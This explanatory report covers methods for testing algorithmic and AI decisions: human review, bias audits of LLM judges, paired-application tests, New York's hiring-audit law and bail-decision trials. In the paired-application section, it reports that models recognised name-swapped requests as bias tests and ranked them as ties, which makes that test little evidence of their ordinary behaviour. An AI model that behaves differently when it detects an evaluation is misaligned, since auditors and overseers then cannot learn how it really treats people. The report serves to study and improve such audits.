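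Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 50%, multiplying the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. The radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 50%. The AI also gives 50%, based only on the same shadow, so the right answer is still 50%. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again, to 4:1, and reports a probability of 80%. If the shadow is harmless, both have made the same mistake, and the AI's agreement has made the radiologist more certain of it.

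Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the study's criterion is expert opinion rather than confirmed disease. The results held up when the researchers built the criterion in other ways, but every version relied on radiologists' opinions, so a mistake common to the profession would not show up. The study also used an academic AI system from 2019. A newer one might be more accurate, but its users could still count the same evidence twice.

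Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI help or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to properly combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment.

### Admissions officers and two scores

Professionals don't always follow an algorithm. In 2022 a selective American university showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues had built two similarly accurate models from slightly different sets of past decisions. The models scored 73.2% of the applicants differently, and the researchers randomly chose which score the officers saw.

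When reviewers saw the higher of the two scores, an applicant's chance of admission rose by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), so the true effect may well be zero. The experiment rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point rise would still increase their chances by about a quarter.

The experiment can't show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them while allowing for some inaccuracy. The university had also presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation. Reviewers may follow an algorithm more closely when its output is the default decision.

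Lee and colleagues varied only what the models disagreed about, so their comparison also cannot show whether the officers notice an error that both models share. Both models had learned from the same university's past decisions. If those decisions undervalued some kind of applicant, both models would probably score such applicants too low, and the officers would have seen a low score whichever model the researchers chose.

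### What makes a second check useful

Suppose an algorithm is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share w of its correct answers. Review then lowers the error rate by

e × c − (1 − e) × w

If the algorithm is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors but overturns 3% of its correct answers slightly raises the error rate, removing errors from 2.5% of cases and adding them to 2.85%. Reviewers have to be more selective when the algorithm is more accurate.

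The share of errors corrected, c, is the product of two probabilities:

c = probability that the reviewer would get the case right alone, given that the algorithm is wrong × probability that the reviewer keeps this answer after seeing the algorithm's

A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether they would be right in the cases the algorithm gets wrong. Suppose the algorithm gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and two reviewers each get 100 wrong. The first reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's, so this reviewer gets 45 of the 50 right. The second learned the job from the people whose decisions trained the algorithm, and 40 of this reviewer's mistakes are among the 50, leaving only 10 right. If both reviewers stick to a correct answer 70% of the time when the algorithm disagrees, the first corrects about 32 of its errors and the second about 7.

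Giving a reviewer information that the algorithm lacks is probably the most reliable way to keep the two from making errors on the same cases. The radiologists benefited from clinical histories that the AI didn't have. In Australian aged care, a reviewer could read the free-text notes that the algorithm doesn't use. A reviewer who sees only the algorithm's inputs can still catch a miscalculation, but is less likely to notice that an important fact is missing.

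To prevent reviewers from giving way, an organisation can make them record a verdict before they see the algorithm's. Many public systems work in the opposite order. RisCanvi, which Catalonia uses to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend, shows officials its rating and lets them confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, cite a report that officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the people it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. (Some of that agreement must be on prisoners who really were low risk.)

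Agudo and colleagues imitated this arrangement in two experiments. Participants read witness statements that pointed towards a defendant's guilt or innocence, and saw a fictitious AI's assessment either before or after giving their own verdict. When the assessment contradicted the statements, participants were less accurate, especially if they had seen it first. The participants were members of the public judging invented cases, but two earlier experiments described in the paper, on pretrial risk and on the carbohydrates in meals, also supported having people make their own judgment first.

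In routine breast screening in England, two readers examine each mammogram, and in some centres the software hides the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices using records of 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. Disagreements go to a third reader or a group, so when the second reader follows the first, some doubtful recalls don't get another look.

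Recalls were slightly more accurate at centres that hid the earlier reader's decision from the later reader. At these centres, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% where the decision was visible. The two groups of centres did not clearly differ in how many cancers they found. Some of the improvement may come from other differences between the centres, because the earlier readers, who had no previous decision to see, also recalled fewer women where the later reader worked blind.

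A verdict that a reviewer reaches before seeing the algorithm's can reveal a disagreement, but someone still has to decide which verdict is right. If reviewers are allowed to change their verdict after seeing the algorithm's, much of the benefit could disappear. Recording their first and final verdicts at least shows how often they change them.

### Which cases should people review?

Few organisations can afford to fully assess every case twice. Suppose an algorithm decides 10,000 cases. It reports low confidence in 1,000 of them and gets 300 of those wrong. It is confident about the other 9,000 but gets 200 of those wrong. The table shows how many of these errors would reach a reviewer.

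| Cases for review | Number of reviews | Errors among them | Confident errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, reviewed blind | 10,000 | 500 | 200 |
| The 1,000 least confident | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |
| A random 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |

Reviewing low-confidence cases is the most efficient way to correct individual errors, but it cannot find errors the algorithm makes with high confidence. Any method that uses the algorithm's output to decide what to check has the same limitation. The American hospital that used the health score asked doctors to consider only patients above the 55th percentile, so the procedure gave them no reason to look at a sick patient whose score was far too low.

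Sending cases to a person when several models disagree has a similar weakness. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 language questions. Judged by the majority view of 100 people, 29 of those answers were wrong, and none of the 29 would have reached a reviewer because the models agreed.

Blind review of every case can find confident errors, but it also raises false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The first readers' recalls led to the discovery of 616 cancers. Blind second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. A check limited to cases the first reader had flagged would have missed all 82. The other 530 women had unnecessary further tests.

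Reviewing a random sample corrects few errors directly, but it shows how common they are. In the example, finding 20 errors among the 900 confident cases sampled suggests about 200 among all 9,000. If most of the 20 involve clients with the same medical condition, the organisation can correct the rule for everyone with that condition, including clients whose cases nobody reviewed.

An organisation that can review 1,000 cases could choose 800 low-confidence cases and a random sample of 200 confident ones. With the error rates above, the sample would contain about four errors, with about a 1% chance of containing none. But if a particular error affects only one confident case in 1,000, a random sample of 200 will miss it 82% of the time.

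These figures include every error that reaches a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer recognises it. For example, if reviewers checked a random sample of the American health scores against patients' later costs, they would share the algorithm's mistake and confirm most of the scores.

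## Which tests find bias in a consistent system before it goes live?

Reviewers of a live system can correct its errors only after it has started making decisions about real people. An organisation can find many errors earlier by running the system on test cases, but the easiest tests detect only inconsistency. A plan that can also find a consistent error has five steps:

1. Choose a criterion for the test cases.
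2. Run identical cases more than once.
3. Change details that should not affect the result, such as an applicant's name.
4. Compare the results with the criterion, and record whether each error is too high or too low.
5. Make the same comparison for separate groups and for unusual cases.

The tester chooses the criterion first because seeing the results may tempt them to pick one that makes the system look good. They repeat the same input before changing any details because some verdicts may change even when the input doesn't.

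| Test | Occasion noise | Sensitivity to irrelevant details | Uniform bias | Bias in one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat identical cases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Change irrelevant details | Only together with repetition | Yes, for the details changed | No | Only if the changed detail causes it |
| Average the errors over all cases | No | No | Yes | Only if it moves the average enough |
| Average the errors within each group | No | No | Yes | Yes, if records identify the group |

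Suppose the home-care authority tests the rule that awards every client 8 hours too few. A client who needs 40 hours gets 32, and still gets 32 when the authority reruns the case or changes the client's name. The rule passes both tests, and would also pass them if it were wrong by 20 hours. The authority can find the error only by comparing the award with the 40 hours the client needs.

A rule that gave all clients 32 hours, whatever their needs, would pass the same two tests. The authority should therefore also test changes that ought to affect the award, such as adding a need for help at night. But the strict rule would pass that test too, because its award would rise by the right amount from the wrong starting point.

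### Choosing a criterion

Testers can score a system on cases with a known answer, either because a written rule settles them, the outcome is already on record, or the tester built the case around a particular answer. This takes little work and leaves little room for argument. But these cases tend to be easier than others, so a system may do well on them and badly on doubtful ones. Models may also have seen published test cases during training.

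When the correct answers to test cases aren't known, an organisation can compare the system's answers with the average judgment of a panel of experts. Each expert should judge every case alone, without seeing the system's answer. The average will still contain any bias the experts share. If the authority used its own assessors, who award 2 hours too few on average, the strict rule would look 6 hours too low instead of 8. Experts who trained elsewhere are less likely to share the assessors' error.

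A panel can also set a range of acceptable answers, which suits medical decisions where several treatments are defensible. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instability Floors* that such ranges come from published guidelines, which come from the same health system whose unequal treatment the tests are meant to detect. An AI system that undertreats all patients alike could stay within the range, and comparing groups would show no difference.

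Sometimes experts disagree about what the system should achieve. Physicians and psychologists in the Polish disability study, for example, seemed to have different ideas of "basic life needs". Averaging their answers would hide the dispute and produce a standard that neither profession accepts. It is better to score the system against each group's answers separately. If the system awards a client 32 hours and one panel says 36 while another says 44, the award is too low by either standard. If the panels say 28 and 36, the test can't show whether the award is too high or too low. Whoever is accountable for the policy then has to choose a standard, preferably in public and before seeing which one the system meets.

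### Measuring the effect of an irrelevant change

If a verdict changes after an irrelevant edit, the edit may not be the cause, because the system might have changed its verdict anyway. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff allow for this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* with a measure they call the excess:

excess = share of verdicts kept on repetition − share of verdicts kept after an irrelevant change

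If a judge gives the same verdict 98% of the time when the same prompts are repeated, but only 80% of the time after the change, then the change altered about 18 verdicts in 100 (0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18) beyond those that would have changed by chance.

This slightly understates the effect. When there are only two possible verdicts, chance can reverse a verdict that the edit also reversed, which restores the original. Suppose the edit reverses a share q of verdicts and chance independently reverses a share r. The share that differs after the edit is q(1 − r) + r(1 − q), and the share that differs on repetition is r, so the excess is q(1 − 2r). In the example r is 0.02, so q is 0.18 ÷ 0.96, or 0.1875. If chance reversed 10% of a judge's verdicts, the excess would be a fifth smaller than the true effect.

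Lukassen and colleagues used the measure to look for nine biases in eight decision models and seven LLM judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. The judges picked the better of two answers. The researchers ran each judge twice on each of 972 original prompts and once on each of 13,251 altered versions. Some alterations swapped the answers, padded one of them or rewrote it in an emotional tone. Others added an invented citation or a claim that most people preferred one answer. With extra versions and a control, there were 12 tests. The researchers counted a result as a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess was above 0.05.

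Each of the eight decision models was biased in at least three tests, and one was biased in eight tests. All of the models reacted to emotional tone and to the order of the answers. All five of the 2026 LLM judges met the threshold for tone, but none met it for order. The table shows the median judge's accuracy before and after two of the alterations.

| Judges and alteration | Before | Better answer altered | Worse answer altered |
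|---|---|---|---|
| Decision models, emotional tone | 99% | 42% | 100% |
| 2026 LLM judges, emotional tone | 97% | 30% | 99% |
| Decision models, invented citation | 66% | 41% | 81% |
| 2026 LLM judges, invented citation | 67% | 31% | 89% |

Both kinds of judge marked down answers that had been altered to include an emotional tone or an invented citation. This made them look more accurate when the worse answer was altered, so a tester who altered only worse answers would have mistaken the bias for skill. Testers should therefore try each alteration on better answers as well as worse ones.

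Repeating the questions would have revealed almost none of this bias, because six of the eight decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on a set of varied user questions. High confidence was little protection either, since an emotional tone in the better answer reversed about half of the verdicts that decision models had given with a probability above 90%.

Some of the fall in accuracy may reflect sound judgment. The better answers had been better mainly because they were clearer and more coherent, and a language model then rewrote them to be emotional. If the rewriting also made them less clear, a judge had some reason to prefer the other answer. Human ratings of the rewritten answers could help separate bias from sound judgment, but the researchers didn't collect any. The same problem may affect the test with invented citations, since some were implausible enough to deserve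 suspicion.

A neutral control helps testers interpret a result. Notes saying an assistant was, for example, a refugee or a Muslim changed no more verdicts than a note saying it was a software engineer. Without that comparison, a tester might have mistaken the judges' slight reaction to any added note for discrimination.

In one test, researchers broke the reasoning in the better of two answers, so a good judge would switch to the other one. Beyond what chance would explain, GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked the flaw 35 times in 100, while the five LLM judges from 2026 overlooked it between 2 and 10 times.

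### When noise looks like bias

Testers who count changed verdicts without measuring how often verdicts change when the same case is repeated may report a bias that isn't there. In the same study, the typical decision model changed fewer of its verdicts after an alteration than the typical 2026 LLM judge in eight of 11 tests. The LLM judges looked worse largely because they were noisier, and after allowing for chance, the typical decision model was less biased in only three tests.

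Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this noise in AI agents that decide in several steps how to treat a patient. They ran one agent ten times on each of 16 cases, with identical wording each time. On average, two runs differed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, which the instructions did not define. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

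An earlier pilot covered four cases and 24 decisions. Six decisions changed when the patient was described as a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, and five changed when the original description was repeated. Without the repeat, the six changes might have looked like discrimination. The pilot was too small to show or rule out an effect, and a wording error affected some of its comparisons.

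Measuring the noise prevents this mistake, but a tester who then looks only at the number of changed verdicts can make the opposite one and miss a real bias. Suppose a noisy model shortlists a borderline applicant 50% of the time when she is named Emily and 60% of the time when she is named Lakisha. In 1,000 pairs of runs, the verdicts will differ in about 500. Only Lakisha is shortlisted in about 300 of those pairs (0.6 × 0.5), and only Emily in about 200 (0.4 × 0.5). If the name had no effect and the rate were always 50%, the verdicts would also differ in about 500 pairs, split 250 each way. The preference therefore doesn't change the total, but the 300 to 200 split clearly reveals it.

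Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the direction of the changes with McNemar's test, which checks whether the numbers of changes in each direction differ by more than chance would explain. Counting the changes beyond those expected by chance works well for systems that seldom change their verdicts at random. For noisy systems, direction is a better guide, but it misses a model that favours Emily in some kinds of case and Lakisha equally often in others.

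An LLM judge that an organisation uses to look for prejudice in text can itself be biased. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four judges 3,822 replies to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two employees lacked stamina. Each judge decided whether the reply supported one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added typing errors to about three words in ten, without changing what the replies meant, and had the judges assess them again. Llama 3.1 8B, the least robust judge, changed 240 verdicts from neutral to one-sided and only two from one-sided to neutral. The share of replies it labelled one-sided rose from about 45% to 51%. GPT-5.4's changes were close to balanced, with 30 verdicts becoming one-sided and 24 becoming neutral.

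Llama always gave its most probable answer, so the typing errors, not random choice, changed its verdicts. A tester who compared one system's tidy text with another's messy text could wrongly conclude that the second was more prejudiced. Ryu and colleagues did not check whether the original verdicts were right, or whether the new ones matched the stereotype. Their results show that a judge can measure bias unreliably, but they do not show how much bias the replies contained.

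### Paired applications

Testers often look for discrimination by submitting two applications that differ in one attribute, usually a name that suggests race or sex. Both applications deserve the same result, so the test is useful even when there is no criterion for what that result should be.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests contained applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

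A result like that is reassuring only if the test could have detected a real difference. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities of known size in the emergency-care rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 positions at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but the smaller estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero, so the test could have missed small disparities in those rankings. Any organisation can run a similar check by secretly altering some results and seeing whether its testers notice.

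Models can also recognise a bias test. When they ranked applications side by side that were identical except for the names, they rated them as tied every time, as they did when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie is therefore little evidence of how a model would rank applicants in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised other comparisons by also varying the quality of the applications, with names balanced across the quality levels. The models then gave that explanation only 2% of the time, and still showed no detectable preference by race. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 positions, an effect at least as large as any demographic difference in those rankings.

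Paired applications do not reveal an error that affects both members of the pair. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked 17 models, in 24 configurations, to rate patients' pain and recommend treatment, varying race and sex either by stating them or through names. None of the 1,386 comparisons in this part of the study showed a significant difference, and the differences in pain ratings were all equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker, because an earlier part with four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

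The same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A paired test would pass both a model that almost never gives that dose and one that nearly always does, even though they can't both be treating these patients correctly.

The pairs also need checking. Young and Matthews recommend several names for each group, because a single name may have associations of its own. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes using a language model to write the altered CVs, and warns that the model may add stereotypes. The two CVs in a pair would then differ in more than the intended attribute, so a person should read a sample of the pairs.

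### How many cases does a test need?

Suppose the authority has a trusted figure for each test case and wants to detect an average error of 2 hours. Errors on individual cases have a standard deviation of 10 hours. The authority accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real error of this size. The number of cases it needs is:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 10 ÷ 2]² = 14² = 196

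With 196 cases, the average error has a standard error of 10 ÷ √196, or about 0.71 hours. The authority flags the system as biased if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors, or 1.4 hours, from zero. If the true average error is 2 hours, it is 0.6 hours, or 0.84 standard errors, above that threshold, so the measured average will exceed the threshold about 80% of the time.

Large errors take far fewer cases to find. Halving the error quadruples the number of cases needed, so a 1-hour error would take 784 cases and an 8-hour error about 13.

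The required sample also grows quickly when the error affects few people. If the rule is 2 hours out for only 2% of clients, a random sample must contain about 9,800 cases to include 196 of them (196 ÷ 0.02). The authority must then analyse those clients separately, because their error moves the average for all clients by only 0.04 hours, which would take about 490,000 cases to detect. If the authority's records show who belongs to the group, it can sample the group directly and needs only 196 cases.

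To save work, a tester might run 20 cases ten times each. A fixed rule makes the same error each time it is run on the same case, so the 200 results contain only 20 independent errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 hours, the standard error is 10 ÷ √20, or about 2.2 hours. A tester who treated all 200 results as independent would calculate 0.71 hours and be far too confident. Repeated runs measure how much a system's answers vary on the same case, but the tester needs new cases to learn how it performs on others.

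Rewriting the same few cases has the same limitation. Ryu and colleagues built their 3,822 replies from just 42 questions, each with 91 pairs of names, so they repeated the analysis for each question, using text with several kinds of error at once. Llama's changes leaned towards taking sides on 41 of the 42 questions, so a few odd questions can't explain the result. When Bellibatlu and colleagues used only four cases, they estimated that their agent disagreed with itself 13.6% of the time. The estimate fell to 8.7% when they used 16.

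### Searching for groups with high error

A tester who doesn't know which group a system misjudges can calculate the average error for many groups and look at the largest. In home care, this might mean comparing clients by diagnosis, age, language and living situation, and then by combinations of these. If a tester checks 100 groups and the system has no bias in any of them, about five will still look biased by chance at the 5% level. The tester can reduce these false alarms by searching one half of the cases and confirming any finding on the other half, or on new cases from the suspected group.

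Groups can also receive different scores because they contain different cases. Vohra and Ravikiran found an apparent effect of −0.32 points on a five-point scale, which suggested that rewording the instructions had biased the models against applicants with Black names. In that part of the study, those names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to −0.01.

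Some groups will be missing from the records or too small for a reliable average. For these, the authority can write test cases with rare conditions, several disabilities at once, extreme values or contradictory information, and ask experts what each client should get. Comparing their answers with the system's may reveal a coding mistake like the one in Arkansas, but it doesn't show how many clients the mistake would affect, because the authority chose the cases.

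### New York City's audit rule

New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use an automated tool to assess applicants or employees only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The city council passed the law in 2021, and it has been in force since 5 July 2023, according to Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit, and penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). They must notify candidates ten business days before using the tool, according to *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for checking the claims of AI agents.

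The law's bias audit checks for possible discrimination by sex, race and ethnicity, not for average error. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group to get an impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of each are qualified. A tool selects 30 qualified men and 30 unqualified women. Both selection rates are 30%, so the impact ratio is 1, although the tool has rejected every qualified woman. Selecting applicants by lottery would also give a ratio close to 1.

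A low ratio doesn't prove that individual decisions were wrong either. If 40 men and 20 women are qualified and the tool selects exactly those people, the ratio is 0.5. That may still deserve attention, since the qualifications may reflect discrimination or have little to do with the job, but the ratio can't show whether either is true.

For tools that give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, half of the men and half of the women might score above the median while all of the top 10% are men. An employer who interviews only the top 10% would then interview no women, even though the ratio of the two groups' shares is 1.

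An auditor can calculate selection rates without knowing who would have done the job well, which an employer often learns late or never, so they are a reasonable first check for large differences between groups. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) includes them as only one part of an audit, alongside reviews of the employer's governance and the risks the tool creates.

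*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rule also doesn't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, or what access the auditor should have. Early compliance seems to have been limited. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 published audits in the first six months.

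The law remains a reference point for other governments, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. Enforcement may become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warns its clients to expect more aggressive action from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which wrote the audit rules, though the warning covers the department's work in general. More enforcement would probably lead to more published impact ratios, but employers would still have to find out separately whether their tools choose the right people.

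## How can a limited trial show whether the system is right?

The best way to judge many decisions is by what happens afterwards, but the decision itself often determines whether anyone finds out. A judge at an American bail hearing decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge releases the defendant, the court later records whether they came back, but if the judge jails them, nobody learns whether they would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes (labels) exist only for people who received one of the possible decisions.

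### Why success on released defendants can mislead

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of judges who can see gang tattoos that the records don't mention. Suppose 1,000 young defendants have identical records. Judges jail the 300 with tattoos, 60% of whom would miss court if released, and release the other 700, 10% of whom miss court. An algorithm that learns from the 700 released defendants predicts a 10% risk for anyone with this record, and a test on other released defendants confirms the figure. But if the court released all 1,000 defendants, 25% would miss court (180 with tattoos and 70 without).

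Such a test also can't show whether the algorithm would improve on the judges, because that depends on how well they already decide. Even a very accurate algorithm could add nothing if judges already ranked defendants perfectly, while a weak one could help if they released people at random.

When an algorithm would jail someone the judge released, records show whether that person returned to court, but when it would release someone the judge jailed, there is no such outcome to check. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a company that made very small loans. It was easy to check the AI where it was stricter than the loan officers but impossible where it was more generous, because those applicants had received no loan to repay.

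### What lenient and strict judges reveal

Noise among human judges supplies some of the missing outcomes. In a busy court, which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose two judges each see 1,000. The strict one releases 800, of whom 100 miss court, and the lenient one releases 900, of whom 130 miss court. The 100 extra releases lead to 30 more missed court dates, so about 30% of the defendants the judges would treat differently would miss court if released. The strict judge's records alone couldn't show this, because they don't include what detained defendants would have done if released.

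The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which this assumption fails because the judges differ in accuracy as well as severity. The judges decide whether people are liable for negligence, and each sees 600 negligent people and 400 careful ones. One judge holds 590 people liable and the other 510. The first judge's total is 80 higher because he holds 240 more negligent people liable and 160 fewer careful ones. A researcher who treated the 80 as one additional group of people would draw the wrong conclusions about them.

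Lenient judges also can't help with a kind of defendant whom every judge jails. For such cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from the experts' decisions if their consistency seems to come from expertise rather than a shared bias.

A single fixed rule ends these natural experiments because the court no longer releases some defendants and jails others with the same recorded facts. A researcher can still compare defendants just above and just below the cutoff, but can learn little from this about people further away. If the rule greatly overestimates a group's risk, the court jails the people whose return to court would have exposed the mistake. An organisation should therefore study its human decisions before it replaces them, and deliberately keep some variation afterwards.

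### A simulation with New York bail cases

Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City arrest records from 2008 to 2013, which covered 758,027 people whom a judge had to either release or jail before trial. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from age, the current charge and criminal record. It combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They tested it on 110,938 other cases. Judges had released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released had missed a court date.

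Some of the judges' mistakes were directly observable. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

The judges may have known the risk but disliked jailing people. To test this, the researchers compared judges who worked in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, and sorted them into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. The researchers then took the people the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were all on record because they had been released, and simulated jailing those with the highest predicted risk. In the simulation, the algorithm achieved the same 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more, and a 20.1% reduction by jailing 6.6 points more.

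A model of the judges' own decisions also did better than the judges, as in Goldberg's study of clinicians. It reached the 9.9% reduction by raising the jailing rate by 4.7 percentage points. Models of individual judges did better too, so the benefit did not come only from averaging many judges. Judges' departures from their usual patterns, perhaps caused by mood or a defendant's appearance, did more harm than good.

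The study's best-known estimates come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm ranked all defendants and decided every case. With the same number of releases, missed court dates fell by 24.7%. Alternatively, the share of defendants in jail could fall from 26.4% to 15.4% with no increase in missed dates.

To get these figures, the researchers had to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released. They assumed these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, which is the assumption that fails in the tattoo example. They also tried the worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges had jailed would have missed court. The reduction in missed dates then fell to about 14%, or 58.3% of the original estimate, and the reduction in jailing fell to about 19%, or 44.2% of the original. Hidden information is therefore unlikely to explain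 the whole gain.

The estimates also assume that judges would follow every recommendation and that the algorithm predicts what judges ought to care about. The second assumption has some support, because ranking defendants by the risk of missing court also reduced arrests for violent crime by 15%. A similar simulation with 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large American counties found smaller reductions, of either 18.8% in missed court dates and new arrests or 24.5% in jailing. But these results all come from simulations of past cases in which no court used the algorithm, and Kleinberg and colleagues say only a pilot could show its actual effects.

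### Running the system silently

A silent trial, in which the system assesses live cases but decision-makers don't see its verdicts, exposes people to the least risk. It shows how well the system handles real records, how often its verdicts differ from human decisions, and whether those differences are concentrated in particular groups. It also shows whether the system was right in cases where the human decision led to a visible outcome.

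Suppose a lender's staff refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the system would have approved 100 of those 300. Had those 100 received loans, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted. A longer trial would add more such applicants without narrowing that range. D'Amour shows that the uncertainty is proportional to the share of applicants whom people refuse and the system would approve. A silent trial is therefore a much better test of a system that is stricter than the staff than of one that is more generous.

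The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the delay, since people continue to get the old decisions even if the new ones are better. Withholding the system's warnings becomes unethical when they concern an immediate danger that somebody could check, such as a likely tumour that the doctor has missed. A hospital should decide in advance who will look at such warnings, even if acting on them spoils part of the comparison.

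### Giving some cases to each

An organisation can decide at random whether a person or the system handles each case. A more cautious version leaves every decision to a person and randomises only whether that person sees the system's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges chose between cash bail and release without payment, and in a random subset of cases they first saw a risk assessment with a recommendation.

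Random assignment solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose the choice is simply between jail and release. The court makes an error if it releases someone who then misses court, or jails someone who would have come back. Nobody can count the second kind directly. But the number of people jailed needlessly equals everyone jailed minus those among them who would have missed court, and the latter equals everyone who would miss court if released minus those who were free and did. The total is therefore:

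errors = 2 × (released and missed court) + jailed − (all who would miss court if released)

The last term is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same on average for both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one group's total from the other's. Suppose that judges without advice jail 200 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those released miss court. With advice, they jail 220 of 1,000, and 105 of those released miss court. The change is 2 × (−15) + 20 = −10, so the advice prevents ten errors per 1,000 cases, even though the total number of errors in each group is unknown. This calculation counts both kinds of error equally, but a court that considers needless jailing worse can give it more weight. The method also requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision, which would not hold if judges told defendants about their scores.

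In interim data from about 1,900 hearings in Dane County, judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. The recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. Following them would have required cash bail too often from people who would not have offended. The Wisconsin assessment was a simpler formula based on nine facts, so these results don't contradict the New York simulation. But they show why a promising simulation of one algorithm is weak evidence about another, or about how judges will use its advice.

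Letting the system make decisions exposes people to its errors, so such a trial is ethical only if informed people are unsure which method is better. It is not ethical if earlier tests have found a serious error against some group, or if a mistake could do irreversible harm that nobody would catch in time. Where the law requires a human decision, the organisation can still randomise whether the decision-maker sees the system's advice.

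### Drawing lots near the cutoff

Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores 60 or more. It could instead draw lots among applicants who score between 55 and 65 and keep the rule for everyone else. The lender would then see how often the people it now narrowly refuses would repay. If they repay well enough to be profitable, the cutoff is too high. Jain, Creel and Wilson wanted lotteries for fairness, whereas this one would collect missing outcomes.

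Drawing lots among applicants near the cutoff costs the lender little, because it expects nearly the same result from those on either side. But like a review of doubtful cases, the lottery misses applicants whose scores are wrong but far from the cutoff, so the lender also needs a small random sample of applicants from the whole range of scores.

It would be wrong to deny people something the law entitles them to, or to jail people the rule would release, to collect data. But a court could release a random selection of defendants who are just over the rule's threshold for jail. That would supply the missing data on what such defendants do when released, though it could be justified only where the risk to the public was low.

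### Choosing people the system knows little about

Another way to learn is to look for people whose results are hard to predict. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, designed an algorithm that chooses which applicants to interview by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The bonus is larger for applicants who differ more from those in the training data, and it shrinks as the algorithm learns about people like them. An ordinary algorithm has no such bonus, so it keeps choosing the kinds of people who have done well before.

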